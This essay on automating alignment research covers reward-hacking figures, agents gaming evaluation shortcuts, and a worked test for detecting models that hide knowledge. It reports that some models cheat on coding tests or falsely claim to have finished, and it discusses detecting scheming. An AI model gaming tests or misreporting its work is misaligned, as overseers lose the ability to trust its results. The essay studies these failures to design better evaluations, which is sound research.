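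Researchers took up all five problems. DeepMind released a set of small grid-shaped test worlds in 2017 that covered every problem in the table except scalable oversight. For side effects, researchers devised penalties for changes an agent can't undo. These worked in simple environments but never became a standard part of training language models. Safe exploration became a branch of reinforcement learning with its own benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Safety Gym of 2019. In Safety Gym, simulated robots have to reach a goal without exceeding a limit on unsafe contacts.

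Work on distributional shift produced many benchmarks, including one made of deliberately degraded photographs. Bowkis and colleagues now worry less about the change from training to deployment, because a developer can keep training a system after release. They worry more about whether skill at an easy task carries over to a harder one that nobody can grade.

Reward hacking began as a thought experiment and is now a common fault. Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem about when it is possible, and Bowkis and colleagues cite recent measurements of how often it happens. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples.

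The most visible later work has been on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking its work is slow or difficult. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the list, helped write the first papers on debate and a related method, amplification, in 2018. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI turned part of the problem into a task with a score, called weak-to-strong supervision, and in 2026 Wen and colleagues gave a team of agents the job of raising that score.

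This history doesn't show that the list caused the work. The influential researchers who wrote it described what they already wanted to do, and then did some of it. There is also no comparison group of equally good problems that they left out. The order of events for scalable oversight is suggestive, though. People could cite and discuss the topic for seven years, but agents could take it up only after someone found a way to score it.

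Progress on more recent alignment lists is harder to track than progress on Bloom's. The Alignment Project's agenda, for example, consists mostly of research questions, such as how to supervise a capable system, which nobody can mark as "solved" on a particular day.

### Can alignment's questions become crisp?

Mathematicians have sometimes made a vague question exact without losing much. Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, asked for a procedure to determine whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. Nobody had yet defined "procedure", so nobody could prove that none existed. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The definitions were arguably more important than the answer, since they became the foundation of computer science.

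Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the most important alignment questions will become exact in this way. They contrast crisp tasks with fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success and may divide reasonable experts. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

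Many open problems in alignment need judgements that a program can't make, because researchers can't directly observe what they care about. They can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. Instead, they use stand-ins, such as honesty tests that a program can score and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

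Combining the results is a second fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The risk looks tiny if the papers are independent, but they may all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and an error in that theory could make all ten wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. Ten independent results lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose the papers all rely on a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming system would pass the tests as easily as a safe one. The same ten results then lower the chance of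 scheming only to about 1 in 41, and another thousand papers based on that theory would barely change it.

Agents would make this worse if they produced papers quickly and shared training data as well as a theory. Each of the ten papers could be correct as crisp research, but a list of only crisp problems would give nobody a reason to examine the assumption the papers share.

### Who designs the test?

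Wen and colleagues are more optimistic about giving agents well-specified problems. They argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, the tests that agents try to do well on. Agents that save people time on well-specified problems also free them to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

The researchers found the design work difficult themselves. They put substantial effort into making their tests hard to cheat, but the agents found shortcuts that none of them had predicted. On mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. For the coding test, the researchers had collected solutions from several AI models so that no single model's style would give the answers away, but the agents worked out how to group the solutions by model and which groups contained more correct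 ones. They also ran the code to see whether it worked, which defeated the purpose of a test about learning from a weak teacher.

Limiting how often agents could submit answers stopped the shortcuts only when the limit was extreme, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts even worked on test data the researchers had deliberately made different. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every idea on entirely new datasets.

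Agents may eventually design the tests too. Bowkis and colleagues warn that flaws in a metric designed by an agent may be harder to spot, and would affect all the later work that used it. In their example of how training such an agent could go wrong, the goal is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but it is easier to train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent could become excellent at those predictions without learning anything about honesty that the existing tests don't already measure.

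### Turning a vague question into a score

"Does this model know something it is not saying?" is a question that many people in alignment would like to answer. It can become a scored task in four steps:

1. **Define "know".** Train 200 copies of a small model on invented documents about a town. For 100 copies, the documents mention a crack in the town's bridge. A copy counts as knowing about the crack if it steers heavy lorries away from the bridge at least 90% of the time when it plans a route.
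2. **Define "not saying".** Train those 100 copies to reply that the bridge is sound whenever someone asks. Give the other 100, which have never read about a crack, the same amount of training to give the same reply. For them it is honest.
3. **Set the task.** A detector gets each copy and a fixed amount of computing time, and has to decide whether the copy is hiding something.
4. **Set the score.** Subtract the share of honest copies that the detector wrongly flags from the share of hiding copies that it catches. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

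A detector that catches 88 of the hiding copies and wrongly flags 12 of the honest ones scores 0.76. A team of agents could start improving on that score the same day.

They might do so by cheating. If they learned how the testers had defined "know", they could ask every copy to plan a lorry route and score nearly 1 with a method that works only for bridges. Using hundreds of different secrets and keeping some out of the agents' reach would make this harder. The detector might also recognise traces of the training in step 2 instead of the concealment. Researchers can test for that by hiding new secrets with new training methods.

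Making the vague question testable necessarily narrows it in other ways. The question was about anything the model might know, including things no person knows, but testers can score only secrets they planted. It was also about models that had come to hide things without being deliberately trained to, and these may conceal information differently from models that people trained to do it. Finally, it was at least implicitly about what the model knew, whereas the detector only has to output yes or no.

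The score also depends on an artificial balance, with half the copies hiding something and half honest. If only 1% of real models hid something of this kind, the same detector would be right about only 7% of the models it flagged, and a developer who read "0.76" as confidence in each result would be badly misled.

The task is still useful, because a method that fails even on planted secrets is unlikely to find real ones. Finke and colleagues built their test models on similar reasoning. Converting the question into a task does harm when getting a high score replaces answering the question as the goal. A list could reduce that risk by printing the original question above the task and what the conversion lost below it, so that an agent or its supervisor can see what a high score leaves open.

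Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other ways to score a method while keeping more of the problem's difficulty. Researchers could use questions that an expert can grade but a non-expert can't, and test whether a method helps non-experts judge correctly. Or they could give an agent the notes and code from a finished research project, too recent to be in its training data, and see whether it continues the work as well as the researchers did. Both keep some of the fuzzy judgement in the task, but they still need someone who knows the right answer, and there will be no such person for systems more capable than any expert.

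### Legible and illegible problems

Some of the most important problems may be missing from every list because the people in charge don't recognise them as problems. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to release a system while such a problem remains unsolved, but they may well release one with an illegible problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai uses two categories for simplicity and treats legibility as a spectrum.

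Dai concludes from this that work on a highly legible problem can do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Suppose that leaders will release a powerful system as soon as they have solved a legible problem, which will take until 2030. A second problem is illegible and would take until 2033. If extra researchers help solve the legible problem by 2028, the leaders release the system two years earlier, which leaves even less time to solve the second. If the researchers instead make the leaders understand the second problem, the leaders wait until 2033, when both have been solved. Funders and researchers also tend to overlook illegible problems, so one more person working on them makes a bigger difference.

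John Wentworth, replying to Dai online, agreed with much of this but for a different reason. He worried less about earlier release than about methods that solve a legible problem by making an illegible one worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. He was also suspicious of any argument against doing something good because others will react badly.

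Dai also anticipated an objection, based on views Christiano had expressed earlier, that work on a legible problem may be necessary preparation for an illegible one. For example, researchers who learn to align today's models gain knowledge and skills they will need to supervise more capable ones. Dai responded by asking whether even less legible problems might be safer and more valuable to prepare for.

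Another commenter thought the central idea was already familiar. In a 2023 talk, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had described choosing his work by asking what would help a company that was about to build transformative AI and was trying to be sensible about it. In Dai's terms, this approach favours problems that companies overlook now but will recognise in time. On this view, the disagreement is mainly about which neglected problems companies will notice without help, rather than whether such problems matter.

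Dai's argument depends heavily on the assumption that leaders will delay release until the legible problem is solved. If competition would make them release the system in 2028 whatever remained unsolved, solving the legible problem by then would help and have no downside, while explaining the illegible one would achieve little unless someone also solved it. Dai also treats release as the dangerous moment, but a company could encounter the illegible problem with a system that it used only internally.

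A problem can be legible to a company's leaders without being crisp. They can understand that a model might deceive its users, even though nobody has an exact definition of deception. A theorem about debate can be perfectly crisp and still mean nothing to them. Both properties matter for automated research, because agents can make measurable progress on a crisp problem and are more likely to be assigned a legible one. A list aimed only at researchers may therefore supply problems that are crisp but not legible to leaders.

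Dai has since published such a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which collects years of posts on neglected problems, including dangers that arise from the interaction between people and AI systems. It names the audiences that still need to understand these problems, from AI researchers and funders to policymakers and their future AI advisers. Dai thinks that leaders' failure to see such problems is itself a problem that is still largely illegible.

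In the same post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests that explaining the problems one at a time might achieve less than convincing decision-makers that there are probably serious problems they can't see, which makes it very risky to decide based only on the ones they can. This warning would cover problems that nobody has managed to write down, but it would be difficult to act on, because a leader who accepted it would have no way to tell when the unseen problems had been solved.

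## Should researchers write up past work or push new work forward before automation?

Many researchers have old projects they never wrote up and a new idea they would rather work on. If agents will soon do most of the research in their area, these researchers may not have time for both. They can write up what they already know, including what failed and why, or try to produce something nobody knows yet, such as a partial theory or a sharper statement of a problem.

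### Knowledge that never reached paper

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare a research field to a mountain that every newcomer has to climb before adding a stone to the top. Much of the climb is hard only because nobody has explained the ideas well. They call the effort of explaining and understanding ideas "interpretive labor", and define research debt as the accumulation of this labor left undone.

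A good explanation saves effort because one person writes it and many people read it. If writing it takes *a* hours and each of *N* readers needs *b* hours to understand it, the total is *a* + *bN*. With enough readers, extra hours of writing lower the total even if they reduce *b* only slightly. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saved nearly 30 hours in total.

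Agents weaken this argument where work is already published. An agent can quickly read a badly written paper and rewrite it for others, so some of that rewriting can wait. It can't do the same for ideas that nobody published. Olah and Carter observe that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, often because the improvements don't suit a journal. Teams also usually don't publish their reasons for dropping a project. The code shows the last version the team tried, but not whether they stopped because the grant ran out or because the lead researcher no longer believed the theory.

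Such knowledge also disappears as people forget or leave the field. In a comment on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, avturchin similarly argued that AI may later speed up the analysis in ageing research, but will depend on measurements that people collected over many years.

Writing well takes a lot of work, though. Olah and Carter warn that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, and that other researchers seldom count the result as a real contribution.

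### Which research will agents do first?

The case for advancing is strongest where agents will be slow to catch up. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, made a forecast on 14 March 2026 that divides the work into four kinds:

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Run a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
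| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for sycophancy | Steady improvement, no date given |
| Formalisation | Define deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Decide what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa also thought that well-scoped mathematics might be automated 6 to 12 months after machine-learning experiments. That now looks too cautious, since OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical proofs seven months later. But those problems already had exact statements. The more important part of the forecast, which covers the 18 months to September 2027, is that people will still have to judge whether a formal statement captures the right worry.

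Other forecasts also put theory last. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores research areas on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insight. A higher score means automation should speed the area up more. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.9 out of 10, AI control (keeping possibly misaligned models from doing harm) 5.8, interpretability 5.5, scalable oversight 4.8 and alignment theory 4.0. The scores combine one person's judgement with ratings from language models, and the weights are uncertain. Most of theory's 4.0 comes from one factor, how little a lack of compute holds it back.

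*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* differs on which fields come first, naming scalable oversight and interpretability, but it also ranks theory and agent foundations last. One commenter expected all the fields to be automated at about the same time, once models can do broad exploratory research. In that case, theorists' work would be automated only shortly after the rest.

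OpenAI's plans suggest how long researchers have before automation. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, people at OpenAI still oversaw research priorities and the evaluation of results in September 2026. By March 2028, the company hopes to have an automated researcher that can generate its own research questions.

### What an hour is worth

A rough comparison needs two formulas. The value of an hour spent writing a record is

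*q* × *v* / *h*,

where *q* is the chance that an agent or its supervisor consults the record, *v* is the value of what it changes if they do, and *h* is the number of hours it takes to write. The value of an hour of new research is

*r* × (1 − *d*),

where *r* is the value of the result if nobody else would get it, and *d* is the chance that agents would soon produce the same thing.

For methods that aim to raise a fixed score, *d* can be very high. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, teams of five agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best idea that experienced researchers had submitted for the same fault. At $4 per agent-hour, model use cost about $128, not including training. The comparison favored the agents because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, but someone deciding how to spend an afternoon should still expect agents to catch up quickly on this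 kind of problem.

Suppose an hour of a researcher's work is worth $300 if nobody duplicates the result, which is twice what Chen and colleagues paid their researchers per hour. If *d* is 0.9 for routine experiments and 0.2 for conceptual work, an hour of routine experiments is worth $30 and an hour of conceptual work is worth $240.

Suppose she could instead spend 20 hours on a careful record of a failed project, with a 10% chance that anyone consults it. The agents in the study by Wen and colleagues cost about $22 an hour, so a record that saves 1,000 agent-hours of rediscovery is worth $22,000 if someone consults it. That averages $2,200, or $110 per hour of writing. She should write the record if she would otherwise run routine experiments, but not if she would do conceptual work.

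A saving of 1,000 hours is also generous, since the nine agents in that study used only 800 between them. The result depends heavily on what the repeated experiment would cost:

| What agents would otherwise repeat | Cost | Value of an hour of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agent-hours | $1,100 | $5.50 |
| 1,000 agent-hours | $22,000 | $110 |
| One large training run | $100,000 | $500 |
| Several large training runs | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |

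Writing up an experiment is worth more than doing routine research when the experiment costs more than $6,000, and more than doing conceptual research when the experiment costs more than $48,000. If agents become ten times cheaper, a write-up that saves 1,000 agent-hours is worth only $11 per hour spent writing it.

Most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues cost relatively little. But they warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Those are the failures to write up first if the aim is to save money.

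Writing up cheap experiments is justified only if the record might change the direction of research or prevent an error. Suppose a record explains why a popular honesty test misses a certain kind of deception. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a developer's $100 million mistake, it is worth $100,000, or $5,000 per hour of writing. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth $50 per hour. Nobody can tell those chances apart in advance, so the researcher has to use her judgement. A new theory might also change the field's direction, which would make *r* far larger than $300.

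She has more control over *q*. During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings among agents. Agents did best when the system copied every finding into their own workspace for them to browse. When they had to query a database, they mostly typed keywords and missed findings they didn't know to look for. The trials were informal, but they suggest that a researcher should send her record to people who run agents instead of only posting it online. If that raised *q* from 10% to 50%, the $110 in the example would become $550.

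### If little time is left

Nesov argued that even unfinished theory is worth advancing, because AI agents could continue it. Replying in the comments on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. A half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but the hours spent on it could have gone to monitoring existing systems or to policy. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested in theory want it to stay relevant.

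The factor of ten is a guess with no calculation behind it, but if it were right, it would reduce the value of an hour of theory from $240 to $24, well below the $110 for writing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting each timeline by its probability and the impact work would have in it. Assuming the record is worth the same on either timeline, writing is worth more than theory only if the researcher puts the chance of short timelines above about 60%.

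However, the discount doesn't favour writing if the record is about the same long-horizon theory. Short timelines then reduce the record's value too, and $11 for an hour of writing is still less than $24 for an hour of theory. The discount is a better argument for recording what she knows about systems already in use.

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas, which could make *r* negative. A researcher can reduce this risk by recording her doubts alongside the theory, including what result would make her give it up. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, thought that if AI help was coming soon, the most important things to have were a way to verify an approach and evidence of whether it would ultimately work. Producing either is new research, but it makes a bad seed easier to reject.

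### Engineering can often wait

In the same discussion, Nikola Jurkovic advised researchers to delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort relative to other kinds of work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* similarly recommends that people concentrate on concepts, insights and threat models, and leave heavy implementation to AI. Africa wants funders to invest in people with good research judgement instead of paying for implementation capacity.

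Suppose a test bed would take a person 300 hours to build at $150 an hour, for a total of $45,000. If agents could build it next year in the same number of hours at $22 an hour, it would cost $6,600. Waiting would mean a year without the test bed, which is acceptable if the test bed is for a theory that isn't ready to test, but not if a company needs it to monitor a model it is already using. Another reason not to wait, which Jurkovic noted, is that engineering-heavy results can be especially good for legibility, so they may help a researcher win support for an agenda.

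### Interviews by agents

The record takes 20 hours if the researcher does all the writing, but she could instead have an agent interview her and draft it for her to correct. If the interview and the corrections take an hour each and the agent costs $50, a record that would save 1,000 agent-hours is worth over $1,000 per hour of her time. Producing the record this way is a better use of her time than conceptual research once the experiment it describes costs more than about $5,300, compared with $48,000 if she does all the writing.

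*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests other low-effort sources, such as internal notes and transcripts of brainstorming sessions. Developers could train AI systems on this material or provide it as context. It would complement the automatic experiment logs discussed earlier.

The drafts will need checking. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse data and write an article about the results. The article looked fine on the surface but had problems with style and accuracy, and rewriting it from scratch seemed easier than fixing it. The staff member gave a 50% chance that AI would manage the task by around late 2028 or early 2029. A failure record doesn't need good style, but if a draft invents a cause for the failure, it could mislead every agent that reads it.

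The interview can also introduce errors. If the agent begins by suggesting why the project failed, a busy researcher may simply agree. The agent should ask for her account first, then point out where it conflicts with the logs. The record should keep her words separate from the agent's interpretation, so that a later reader can reject either one and still use the other.

Based on these numbers, a researcher with several abandoned projects would do the interviews first, starting with the failures that took the most resources and those that surprised her most. She could then return to conceptual work and leave the polishing until agents can do it well. Someone about to leave the field has no new research to give up, so even the 20-hour record may be worth writing.
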